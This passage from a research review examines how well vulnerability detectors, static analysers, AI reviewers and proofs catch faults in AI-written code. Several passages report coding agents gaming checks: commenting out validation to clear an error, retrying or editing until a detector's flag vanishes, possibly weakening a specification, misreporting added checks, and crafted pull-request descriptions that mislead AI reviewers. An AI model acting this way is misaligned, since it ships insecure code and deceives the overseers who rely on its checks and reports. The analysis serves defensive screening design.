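|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 79.6% | 78.9% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| VulBERTa | 81.2% | 81.9% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
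| Devign | 80.1% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 84.3% |
| ReVeal | 80.4% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| VulCNN | 81.9% | 83.6% | 74.7% | 73.7% |

All five detectors in the 2024 study flagged clean functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so they were close to guessing both on faults that cross functions and on those that don't. The clean functions included patched versions of the vulnerable ones, and such detectors rarely tell the two apart. F1 was 53% to 56% for cross-function faults and 60% to 61% for the others, mainly because a smaller share of the functions in the cross-function test were vulnerable, about 40% compared with 48%. The table therefore does not really support the study's conclusion that cross-function faults are harder to detect.

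The study's count of cross-function faults is more useful than its comparison of detectors, which are now old. Researchers have since tried to supply the missing context, but simply adding more code does not work well. When Li and colleagues (2026) also gave UniXcoder the related functions and global variables, its accuracy on a balanced version of PrimeVul fell from 56.7% to 54.2%. A larger model, given selected, summarised context and trained to reason about it, reached 67.8%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the reasoning, since accuracy was still 65.4% without the step that selects and summarises the context.

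*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent benefit from extra code. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54% when it was also given the functions that the target function calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 98%. All the functions tested were vulnerable, so the high recall may just mean that a model flags almost everything.

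Letting an agent decide what to read looks more promising. Sun and Meng tested this on 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions. The share of pairs in which a model judged both versions correctly rose from 19–26% to 30–42%. However, the models gave the wrong explanation for 26–55% of the vulnerable functions they flagged.

Newer tools may have little trouble crossing files as such. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a benchmark study of Snyk's own static analyser and AI agents, reports that Claude Code with the Opus 5 model found 53 of 62 cross-file vulnerabilities (85%) and 32 of 46 within a single file (70%). Most of the single-file vulnerabilities it missed were cross-site scripting or belonged to categories that its review policy excluded. But in 38.4% of the tasks in a harder test, the repository-search benchmark by Priyanshu and colleagues,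 no model named a correct file.

### Which limits weigh more on agent-written code

Cross-function faults and unwritten permission rules are problems in both human-written and AI-written code. The 2024 study took its examples of cross-function faults from human-written projects. Models probably learned the allocation overflow from code written by people, since Blain and Noiseux suspect that most C code online lacks the size check. They did not run COBALT on human-written programs, so it is unclear whether models leave out the check more often than people do.

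Invented packages are a much bigger problem in agent-written code than in human-written code. A person can mistype a package name, but is less likely to make up a plausible one and use it without checking its documentation. An agent may also install the package itself. *PackMonitor* warns that the attacker's code could then run in the agent's environment before any screen has examined the finished program.

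Missing checks are probably also a bigger problem in agent-written code than in human-written code, although the evidence is thinner. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that models learn to produce code that runs and meets the literal request, so they often omit unrequested input validation and permission checks. The review cites an audit of 200 applications built mainly by prompting an AI, in which over 90% had at least one vulnerability and broken access control was the largest category. It mentions no comparable figure for human-written applications.

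Asking for secure code may not help much. In Blain and Noiseux's smaller set of programs, explicit security instructions reduced the share that COBALT flagged from 64.8% to 60.8% and made almost no difference for memory allocation.

Agents sometimes remove existing checks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) records a case in which an agent got rid of a type error by commenting out the validation code that caused it. A reviewer could notice this by comparing the old and new versions, but a detector that receives only the new function can't make that comparison.

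## Testing the detectors on AI-written code

A limited literature search found no published test of LineVul, VulBERTa or LLMxCPG (a newer detector that combines a language model with a graph of the program) on AI-written code, though one may exist. In September, *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) still listed as an open question whether these three detectors keep their F1 on functions written by language models. Its introduction warns that such detectors may not carry over to AI-written code, but the study it cites for this, by Ding and colleagues, tested only human-written functions.

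Part of the reason may be that researchers studying vulnerability detection and those studying code generation work on different languages. Detection research concentrates on C and C++, whereas Firouzi and Ghafari found that the code-generation benchmarks in papers from 2025 mostly used Python. Detection and code-generation benchmarks also covered different mixes of weaknesses.

### The closest direct test

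Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, came closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned CodeBERT as a detector on more than 500,000 vulnerable snippets that the static analyser CodeQL had found in public repositories. They then tested it on code from four language models. Each model wrote 25 completions for each of 40 Python or JavaScript programming scenarios designed to elicit particular weaknesses. The detector removed the completions it flagged as vulnerable, and CodeQL checked the rest.

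The table counts a scenario as vulnerable if CodeQL found a fault in at least one completion. It leaves out scenarios where CodeQL could not analyse any of the completions.

| Model that wrote the code | Vulnerable scenarios without the filter | Vulnerable scenarios with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 19 |
| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 | 7 of 20 |
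| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 | 2 of 24 |

The total number of vulnerable scenarios fell from 77 to 16, so the detector recognised many faults in AI-written code. This is evidence that its skill transfers to such code, but the skill is narrow. CodeQL supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the test measured how well the detector imitated CodeQL and did not count faults that CodeQL misses.

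The test also did not measure false positives, so a filter that rejected nearly everything would have done very well. In 15 of the 85 scenarios, the filter left no completion that CodeQL could analyse, and the published counts do not show how many of the rejected completions were clean. Chan and colleagues tested the detector on human-written code from pull requests, where they checked the vulnerable examples by hand. Its recall there was 63% and its precision 59%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. They did not repeat that measurement on the models' code.

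The filter worked best on text-davinci-003. Chan and colleagues suggest that this model's code most resembled what developers write. But the model also had the lowest share of vulnerable scenarios before filtering (78%), and may have written fewer vulnerable completions in each. A scenario stays vulnerable if the detector misses even one vulnerable completion. If it misses 10% of them at random, a scenario with two has a 19% chance of staying vulnerable, and one with twenty has an 88% chance.

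*SecureQwen* (2025) makes the broader claim that its Python detector works on both human-written and AI-written code. Its data came from GitHub, an existing code collection and GPT-4o, and its F1 scores of 84% to 99% cover all three sources. A combined score can hide a much lower score on GPT-4o's functions. If the detector was also trained on GPT-4o's code, even a separate score for those functions would not show that training on human-written code alone is enough to detect vulnerabilities in AI-written code.

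### What LLMVul contains

LLMVul is the most obvious dataset for the missing test, because its functions come from real projects. To build it, Farhad and Dass searched about 321,000 commits in 1,200 popular C and C++ repositories for signs of an AI tool, such as the co-author tag that some agents add. They found such signs in 7,018 commits (2.2%). After removing duplicates, they had 21,430 functions from 226 repositories, dated from November 2022 to September 2026.

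Machine-written tags marked 89% of the functions as AI-written, and developers' own phrases, such as "generated with ChatGPT", marked the rest. Both kinds of sign apply to a whole commit, so a person may have written or edited some of the functions in it. The sample is also lopsided, with Claude Code producing 66% of the functions and one project, Serial Studio, supplying 29%.

Farhad and Dass extracted functions only from the lines that each commit added. This works for a function that an agent wrote from scratch. If the agent changed three lines of an existing function, the added lines don't form a complete function, so the method probably drops most such edits, which a screen would also have to check.

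The labels come from running three tools on each function: Semgrep, Flawfinder (a scanner that looks for calls to a list of risky functions), and a set of 54 text patterns. A function counts as vulnerable if at least two tools flagged it and as safe if none did.

| Tools that flagged the function | Functions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,211 | Safe |
| One | 2,679 | Uncertain, left out |
| Two or three | 1,540 | Vulnerable |

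Leaving out the uncertain functions probably makes the test easier, since those are the ones on which the tools disagree.

### Why the labels reward imitation

All three tools rely heavily on recognisable text, especially the names of risky functions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than it seems. A call to `strcpy` can trigger all three even if the buffer is large enough. Of the functions labelled vulnerable, 63% are classified under one of two buffer weaknesses, and another 27% have only the general type "use of a dangerous function". Only 45 functions have an integer overflow.

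A detector that copied the tools would get a perfect score on these labels. Suppose that 20 functions in a batch of 1,000 are vulnerable. The tools flag 70 functions, including 10 of the vulnerable ones. Detector A flags the same 70. Detector B flags 18 of the 20 vulnerable functions, including nine that the tools also flagged, and wrongly flags 18 functions that the tools passed.

| | Recall by the tools' labels | Precision by the tools' labels | True recall | True precision |
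|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 14% |
| Detector B | 13% | 25% | 90% | 50% |

Detector B is far better, but it would score far below A against these labels. Whenever B flags a fault the tools miss, such as an unguarded allocation or a missing permission check, the result counts as a false positive because the function is labelled "safe". Fine-tuning a detector on LLMVul, which Farhad and Dass propose as another use, would train it to repeat the tools' errors.

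Farhad and Dass separately judged 100 of the flagged functions by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They could have agreed that most of the flags were wrong, and they do not report how many of the 100 they confirmed. They also checked none of the functions labelled safe, so the number of missed faults is unknown.

LLMVul does not record which line is at fault either, only where each function begins and ends, so it cannot be used to test the second stage. Running the tools again would produce line numbers, but these would mostly mark risky calls.

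A researcher could still use the dataset to test whether LineVul's scores shift on AI-written code, by running it with its old threshold on LLMVul's functions and on human-written functions of similar length from the same repositories. A large difference in the share it flags would show a shift, but the researcher would need better labels to tell whether the extra or missing flags were correct.

### FormAI and what followed

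*The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2023) is older but has stronger labels and also gives line numbers. GPT-3.5 wrote its 112,000 C programs, which average 79 lines. To keep the programs varied, each prompt combined one of 200 subjects, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited".

The labels come from ESBMC, a bounded model checker. This kind of tool turns a program into a logical formula and asks a solver whether any run of up to k steps breaks a safety rule:

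BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(s₍ₖ₋₁₎, sₖ) ∧ [¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)]

Here s₁ to sₖ are successive states of the program, each consisting of its position in the code and the values of its variables. I requires the first state to be a possible starting point, T requires each later state to follow from the one before, and φ is the safety rule. For a program that passes a user's input to `greet`, the rule might be that no write goes past the end of `buf`, and the solver could return a 24-character name that breaks it. Such a counterexample identifies the line where the rule fails.

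ESBMC found violations in 57,389 of the 106,139 programs it checked, or 54%. Tihanyi and colleagues describe these labels as free of false positives. But as with COBALT's proofs of overflow, a violation does not show that an attacker could exploit the program. One example program in the paper reads two numbers and prints their sum. It counts as vulnerable because the sum of two very large numbers overflows, although a user would gain nothing by causing the overflow.

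The "not vulnerable" labels are less reliable. ESBMC had 30 seconds per program and followed each loop for only one pass, so it could miss a loop that overruns a buffer on its 25th pass. It checks for memory and arithmetic errors but not, for example, command injection. Overflows in `scanf` or the related `fscanf`, C functions for reading input, made up 45% of all its findings, so, as with LLMVul, a detector could score well on much of the data by recognising a function name.

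In *SecureFalcon*, Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on FormAI and on a collection of mostly human-written code. They report 94% accuracy at separating vulnerable from clean code. About 77% of the FormAI test items were vulnerable and 81% of the items in the other test set were clean, so always giving the more common answer would be about 77% accurate on the first set and 81% on the second.

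The FormAI part of the test also seems to overlap with the training data. A program with several faults appears several times in the data. After cleaning, there were 55,374 vulnerable items for training and 15,533 for testing, a total of 70,907, but FormAI has only 57,389 vulnerable programs. If each item is a whole program, as the average length of 272 words suggests, at least 13,518 of the test programs (87%) were also in the training set. Ferrag and colleagues say they removed duplicates, but perhaps only within each set.

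The collection's second version is larger, with about 331,000 programs from nine models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis that found at least 62% of them vulnerable, with only small differences between the models. In *VulnScout-C*, Lassoued, Mbarek and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on this version and on 33,565 AI-written programs of their own. They kept a program only if ESBMC and a language model both confirmed its intended label. But the language model was given that label beforehand, which makes its agreement less independent.

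Lassoued and colleagues then tested the detector on 250 short programs that people had written for the purpose. Recall was 86% and precision 85%. Since 60% of the programs were vulnerable, these figures imply a false-positive rate of 23%, and if only 2% were vulnerable, precision would be about 7%. The experiment also trained the detector on AI-written code and tested it on human-written code, whereas a screen for AI-written software needs the reverse.

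### Where better labels could come from

Each way of labelling AI-written code proves something different.

| Source of the label | What "vulnerable" establishes | What "clean" leaves open | Line it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | The code matches a rule | Faults that match no rule | The line that matches |
| Human review | A reader judged the code vulnerable | Faults the reader overlooked | Any line the reader marks |
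| Model checking | Some input breaks a stated safety rule | Faults outside the rules or the search limit | The line where the rule fails |
| Exploit test | An attack works in the test environment | Faults the attack does not trigger | Often only the line where the program crashes |

Nong and colleagues call a similar ordering the "evidence ladder". A working exploit is stronger evidence than a label because it demonstrates that the vulnerability exists. Of the 24 collections of tests and exploits they examined, 23 had independently checked labels. However, working exploits take a lot of effort to produce. They cite a benchmark whose creators went through 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 working exploits.

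SecRepoBench and SecureVibeBench, two benchmarks for coding agents, run exploit tests on code that agents write inside real repositories. Farhad and Dass cite a SecRepoBench result in which GPT-5's first attempt was both correct and secure in 39.3% of tasks. The other 60.7% includes code that did not work, so not all of it is vulnerable. The 39.3% may also include vulnerable code, because each test checks for one known fault and the agent may have introduced another.

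A good set of labels would therefore use exploits to confirm vulnerable functions, and human reviewers to look for other faults and mark the vulnerable lines. For human review to add anything, the reviewers should not know which tools flagged a function or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would start with detectors trained on human-written code and then frozen, including their thresholds. Setting the threshold on AI-written code would hide one of the failures the experiment is meant to find. The researchers could also report results with a recalibrated threshold, to separate a shift in scores from a loss of ranking ability.

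Next, they would need human-written and AI-written code for the same tasks. They could take changes that developers made to real projects, remove them, and give coding agents the original task descriptions and the rest of each repository. Both versions would have to pass the project's tests, so that unfinished functions do not count as AI-written code. Improta and colleagues also paired human-written and AI-written functions, but without a repository or tests. The changes should be newer than the training data of both the detectors and the agents, since either could perform better if it had been trained on the human version.

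The same reviewers should label the human-written and AI-written versions using the same methods. If the human labels came from CVE fixes and the AI labels from exploits, a difference in recall could come from the labeling. For the second stage, reviewers would mark every line where a programmer could reasonably fix the fault, and ranking any of those lines in the top 10 would count as correct. The results should be compared with a random ranking, which is more likely to place a marked line in the top 10 when the function is shorter.

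Ghanem proposes a ratio that suits the main comparison:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own faults ÷ miss rate on faults from an independent source

If a detector misses 40% of an agent's faults and 20% of human ones, ρ, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 2. If 2% of the agent's functions are vulnerable, then 0.8% of its functions are vulnerable and pass the screen, twice the 0.4% predicted from the miss rate on human faults. Ghanem hypothesizes that ρ will exceed 1 when the same kind of model writes and checks the code, because both may have learned the same wrong idea of what is normal. The agent's faults and the human ones should have the same mix of weakness types, or ρ will partly reflect differences in the mix.

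The researchers should report results separately for each agent and release date. An average could hide the fact that a detector works on one agent's code and fails on another's, and an old result may not apply to a new model. Kaniewski, Holstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vulnerability Handling of AI-Generated Code* that developers often prompt for similar tasks more than once, which scatters the same fault through a project in slightly different forms. Testing a detector on ten variants of one fault gives much less information about it than testing it on ten separate faults.

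### How many functions it would take

The number of vulnerable functions needed to measure recall r within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ e²

The number of vulnerable functions needed to estimate recall is largest when recall is 50%. For a margin of error of five percentage points, that number is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 385 rounded up. At 2% prevalence, a random sample would need about 19,250 functions to contain 385 vulnerable ones. A reviewer spending five minutes on each function would take about 1,600 hours to read the sample.

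Comparing recall on human-written and agent-written code requires a larger sample than measuring recall on either alone. With 385 vulnerable functions in each group, the margin of error on the difference in recall is about seven points. Reducing it to five requires 769 in each group. Measuring recall separately for five agents, each with a five-point margin, requires 1,925 AI-written vulnerable functions.

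These figures also assume that the functions are independent. If each repository supplies ten vulnerable functions and the detector's results within a repository have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 385 to 732.

LLMVul seems large enough, since reviewers would have to confirm only a quarter of its 1,540 flagged functions to reach 385 vulnerable ones. But with these they could measure recall only on faults that pattern-based tools can find. To measure recall on the faults those tools missed, they would also have to search the functions labelled safe. If 1% of those are vulnerable, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 vulnerable functions, which would give a margin of error of about 22 points.

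The test would need fewer functions if agents worked on tasks at places where people have already introduced vulnerabilities. If 40% of the agents' versions were vulnerable, about 960 functions would be enough for a five-point margin. Such tasks favour familiar human faults, so the detectors' recall might be lower on ordinary work. It could also be difficult to find enough tasks. At the yield of the benchmark that Nong and colleagues cite, 385 working exploits would require about 7,500 CVEs, although fewer could be enough if several agents attempted each task.

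The false-positive rate is much easier to measure, because clean functions are plentiful. A random sample of 2,000 clean AI-written functions would be enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The sample has to come from ordinary tasks, because a detector may be unusually likely to flag clean code written at the site of an old vulnerability.

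## Using the screen before deployment

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to print customers' nicknames on receipts. The agent edits twelve C functions. One of them used to trim each name to 20 characters before passing it to `greet`, but the agent removes the trimming because nicknames can be longer. It runs the project's tests, commits the result and opens a pull request. A server then builds the program, repeats the tests and runs a static analyser. A developer reads and merges the changes, and the team later builds and deploys a release.

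A two-stage detector could run before the commit, on the pull request or just before the release. Before the commit, its flags would go back to the agent, which can rewrite the code at once. On the pull request, they would go to a human or AI reviewer, with the suspect lines marked. Just before the release, a flag would block deployment until somebody dealt with it.

The shop's new vulnerability is hard to catch in all of these positions. The edit exposed `greet` to long nicknames without changing `greet` itself, so a screen that examines only changed functions would not check it. Including the functions that the changed ones call would only partly help, because the text of `greet`, and therefore its score, is the same as before. A reviewer may even have correctly dismissed an earlier flag on `greet` because the caller trimmed the name. The team would have to record that reason and reopen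 the flag when the caller changes.

### Ordering a review or granting release

A team can use the detector to select changes for extra human review while keeping its usual checks for the rest. A fault the detector misses is then about as likely to be caught as it was before. If the team instead releases unflagged changes without human review, every fault the detector misses goes into use.

Both decisions concern whole changes, not single functions. For a change of m functions, with prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

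clean changes flagged = 1 − (1 − f)^m

unflagged changes with a vulnerable function = 1 − [(1 − π)(1 − f) ÷ ((1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − r))]^m

The table applies these formulas to code changes that each contain twelve functions, assuming that 2% of functions are vulnerable and that functions are independent. It covers the hypothetical detector from the first section and two detectors that Le and Huynh tested on human-written code.

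| First stage | Clean changes flagged | Unflagged changes with a vulnerable function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.5% |
| Invented detector (80% recall, 5% false positives) | 46% | 5.0% |
| Word-based classifier | 89% | 12.8% |
| UniXcoder | 1.3% | 20.8% |

The hypothetical detector has twelve chances to raise a false alarm on each clean change, so it flags almost half of them. If every change it passed were released, one in 20 of those released would contain a vulnerability. UniXcoder would rarely send a change to a reviewer, but releasing everything it passes would be nearly the same as having no check.

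Using the detector to decide what gets reviewed first is less risky, but reviewers may relax when they see no flag. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on automation bias in which people overlooked problems that an automated aid had not flagged. To guard against this, a team could have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged changes in full, which would also help it estimate the detector's recall.

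### How the other checks compare

The detector would be one check among several.

| Check | Main cost | Faults it can find | Line it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | Under a second per function, plus false alarms | Those that resemble its training examples | The highest-ranked line, often even on a false alarm |
| Static analyser | Writing rules and reading false alarms | Those that match a rule | The line that matches |
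| AI reviewer | Can exceed 100,000 tokens per program | A wide range, including some faults in logic | Usually some line, often the wrong one |
| Running the code | Building it and choosing inputs | Those that an input triggers | The line where the program fails |
| Machine-checked proof | A specification and a very long proof | Every violation of the specified property | None if the proof succeeds |

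A test with a 30-character nickname would probably crash the shop's program, but the existing tests may contain only short names. A static analyser might flag the `strcpy` in `greet`, as it probably did before the change.

The share of a static analyser's warnings that are correct varies a lot. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) ran four analysers on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers shared. They chose 114 files in which the analysers had raised 141 warnings, checked the warnings by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. Many of the other warnings flagged harmless code, such as a memory copy whose size the program had already checked.

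### AI reviewers and their false alarms

Belozerov and colleagues then asked three language models to find and fix the security issues in each file. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 56 confirmed vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44. All three models are now more than a year old.

The developers had supplied some of the faulty code, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written most of the rest. Counting the published results by who wrote the code gives a small direct comparison.

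| Vulnerabilities found | In AI-written code (31) | In code supplied by developers (25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 (84%) | 20 (80%) |
| GPT-5 | 23 (74%) | 21 (84%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26 (84%) | 19 (76%) |

The differences go in both directions and are small enough to be due to chance, so these reviewers did about equally well on both kinds of code. The result may not apply to a two-stage detector trained only on human-written code. Some of the developers' code may itself have come from an AI system.

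Recall for faults in general is probably lower than the reported figure of about 80%, because the study included only vulnerabilities that at least one static analyser had flagged. It left out the faults that the analysers missed, for which a team would most want another check. The models also raised false alarms. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four types of weakness in a file containing a single harmless line that printed a fixed message. The models had been told in the prompt that they "must find security issues", which invited such reports. Belozerov and colleagues do not give the false-alarm rate over the 66 files without a confirmed vulnerability.

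Results from 2026 differ widely. *Trusting the Tool* tested models on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Without an analyser, DeepSeek's flash model found 78% of the vulnerable versions when it reasoned first, but cleared only 36% of the patched ones. With reasoning off, it found 45% and flagged about 27% of the patched versions.

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) tested four models as agents that could read, compile and run 173 Rust programs built from 42 known vulnerabilities. The models correctly judged whether a program was vulnerable 56% to 65% of the time. Calling every program vulnerable would have been right 55% of the time, since 95 of them were. The models' F1 for naming the vulnerable lines was only about 20%. On the vulnerable programs, a Claude Opus model scored about 40%, while the first four scored 24% to 30%. Assuming each model examined each program once, GPT 5.4 used about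 116,000 tokens per program and Qwen 3.6 Plus about 870,000.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports a much better figure from using its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. The confirmed findings include faults that maintainers may choose not to fix, for example because attackers are unlikely to reach them.

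These results can all be true because a search for vulnerabilities can be limited to cases with good evidence, while a screen has to reach a verdict on every change, including the doubtful ones. The 94.2% figure measures precision, not how many vulnerabilities the models missed or how often they would flag a clean change. Anthropic also prioritized severe findings, so the confirmation rate might differ among the other 31,590 candidates.

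Even high-precision detection still requires people. Anthropic says human checking limits how many vulnerabilities it can report. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported by November.

Many of these findings give a file and line, such as line 733 of `sha.c` in the encryption library wolfSSL. But two of the entries for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, list a line in `sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc`, which is part of a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. That line shows where the tool caught the error, and a developer still has to find the cause in FreeRDP.

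AI reviewers have a clearer advantage on logic bugs, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A team may therefore gain more from giving a strong model the code and asking it to look for bugs than from building an elaborate pipeline.

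### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can rule out a kind of fault for every input, which no amount of testing or reviewing can do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. The proofs cover every possible input up to a limit.

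According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, for inputs under 64 MB. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover parts of a library that the tests never call.

The proofs are also very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. In total, Claude wrote 180 million lines. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone, and Claude's work suggests that this is changing. Still, an agent that changes a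 function would have to redo at least part of the proof, so a team would probably reserve proofs for its most exposed code.

A failed proof attempt can be more informative for a reviewer than a successful proof, which points to no line of code because there is no violation to report. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs while building the proofs, including a buffer overflow that the fuzz tests had missed in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Proofs can also find bugs that AI reviewers miss. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in the Monad blockchain that formal verification found after Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked them.

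But a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. If the shop's program printed another customer's nickname on a receipt, a proof that it never crashes would still be valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

### Sending findings back to the agent

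The quickest way to use a finding is to return it to the model that wrote the code. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with four Claude models and 26 Python tasks designed to elicit nine types of weakness. After a model wrote a program, a second copy of the model reviewed it. The pipeline added background on the weaknesses the reviewer reported, such as real examples and advice on fixing them. The first copy then repaired the program. In another version, the first copy also received the findings of two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. Surikov ran each version ten times per model and counted the analysers' findings before and after the repair.

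| Findings per program | Before repair | After the AI reviewer's comments | With analyser findings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Average | 1.34 | 0.78 (−42%) | 0.58 (−57%) |

Adding the analysers' findings helped every model, though it helped Sonnet 5 only slightly. But the same analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, also scored the result. A model given an analyser's findings can remove the flagged pattern without making the program safer, and the score would still improve. The 42% reduction is better evidence because the models did not receive the analysers' findings in that version.

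Even this figure has weaknesses. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair that deleted a risky feature would have counted as a success. Surikov also did not have the model rewrite its program without receiving any comments, so part of the improvement may come simply from having a second attempt.

Repairs also introduced new problems. Depending on the model and version, 15% to 22% of repairs added at least one type of finding that was absent before. When given the analysers' findings, the models made 1,040 repairs and introduced 278 new findings, or 0.27 per program. The repaired programs had 0.58 findings on average, so almost half of the remaining findings were new. A team that lets an agent repair its own code therefore needs to screen the whole repaired version again, preferably with a different check from the one that supplied the original findings.

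### Retrying until nothing is flagged

Agents can repeat this process automatically. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts at a task are vulnerable, and a detector has 50% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The agent starts from scratch whenever the detector flags its code, and delivers the first attempt that passes.

Of 100 first attempts, 30 are vulnerable and 15 of these pass. Another 70 are clean, of which 63 pass. So 78 attempts pass, and 15 of them (19%) are vulnerable. The 22 flagged tasks get a new attempt with the same odds, so the share stays at 19% however often the agent retries:

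vulnerable share of delivered code = π(1 − r) ÷ [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here π is the share of attempts that are vulnerable. The agent needs only 1.28 attempts per task on average, and none of the delivered code is flagged. Anyone who judged the process by its remaining flags would think it had worked perfectly.

The outcome depends heavily on what happens after a flag. The next table uses the same error rates throughout.

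| After a flag | Vulnerable programs delivered per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| The team ignores it | 30 |
| A person fixes every real fault in the flagged code | 15 |
| The agent starts again, with the same odds each time | 19 |
| The agent edits the code until the flag disappears, fixing half of the flagged faults | 22 or 23 |
| The agent starts again, but always fails on the same 30 tasks | 30 |

The last row shows the worst case, in which the agent always gets certain tasks wrong. If the detector has a 50% chance of missing the fault each time, a vulnerable version eventually passes, and the retries only hide the 15 faults that the detector caught the first time. Real agents probably fall between this case and one where attempts are fully independent, since some tasks are harder than others.

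Editing the flagged code beats starting again only if the agent fixes more than about 72% of the flagged faults. Otherwise, too many of its edits remove the flag but leave the fault. A team can avoid both problems by sending the change and the flagged version to a person after the first flag. If that takes too much time, a limit of one retry would still be safer than no limit. In the worst case, it would result in 22 or 23 vulnerable programs being delivered instead of 30.

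Retrying is harmless with a proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. In the formula, recall is then 100% for violations of the specified property, so the vulnerable share is zero. But the agent must not be able to change the specification, or it could retry until it found one that was easy to prove.

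### Whether AI reviewers defer to the detector

An AI reviewer given the detector's results might simply accept them. *Trusting the Tool* tests this most directly. The researchers gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser. They falsified some of the notes, reporting either a missing check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 verdicts.

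False assurances were the most harmful. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat found from 75% to 64%. In a follow-up test, four of seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. With false alarms, deepseek-chat's accuracy on patched functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%.

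A wrong flag from a two-stage detector may therefore do little harm, because an AI reviewer is likely to check it. Reporting that a function passed is riskier. The study's assurances were specific claims about a line of code, so a general "passed" might have less effect, though *Trusting the Tool* also cites an experiment in which general labels ("safe" or "vulnerable") influenced all eight models tested. A simple precaution is to give the reviewer the flags without reporting which functions passed.

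Giving deepseek-chat all of the analyser's true notes raised its accuracy by two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 7. Giving it only the notes about operations that the fix touched raised accuracy by six points. Both gains could be due to chance. So a second stage may not improve an AI reviewer's verdict much, even if it names the right line.

Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help either. The best one raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to choose it, but by only 7 or 8 points on new ones, which was not statistically significant. It worked better to have the model check each note in a separate step and then show it which notes the code contradicted. This raised detection from 54% to 66%, though the gain for a second model was half as large and not significant. However, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the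 analyser's true warnings in the checking step, which is a drawback for a screen.

What a coding agent writes about its own change can also influence an AI reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which carefully crafted pull-request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems. In *RUSTMIZAN*, misleading comments and names reduced the models' F1 for vulnerable lines by about 27%. The misleading text in both experiments was deliberate, and most coding agents don't try to mislead. But an agent may well mistakenly report a length check it never added, so the reviewer should probably judge the code before reading the description.

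### When a cheap first stage is worth having

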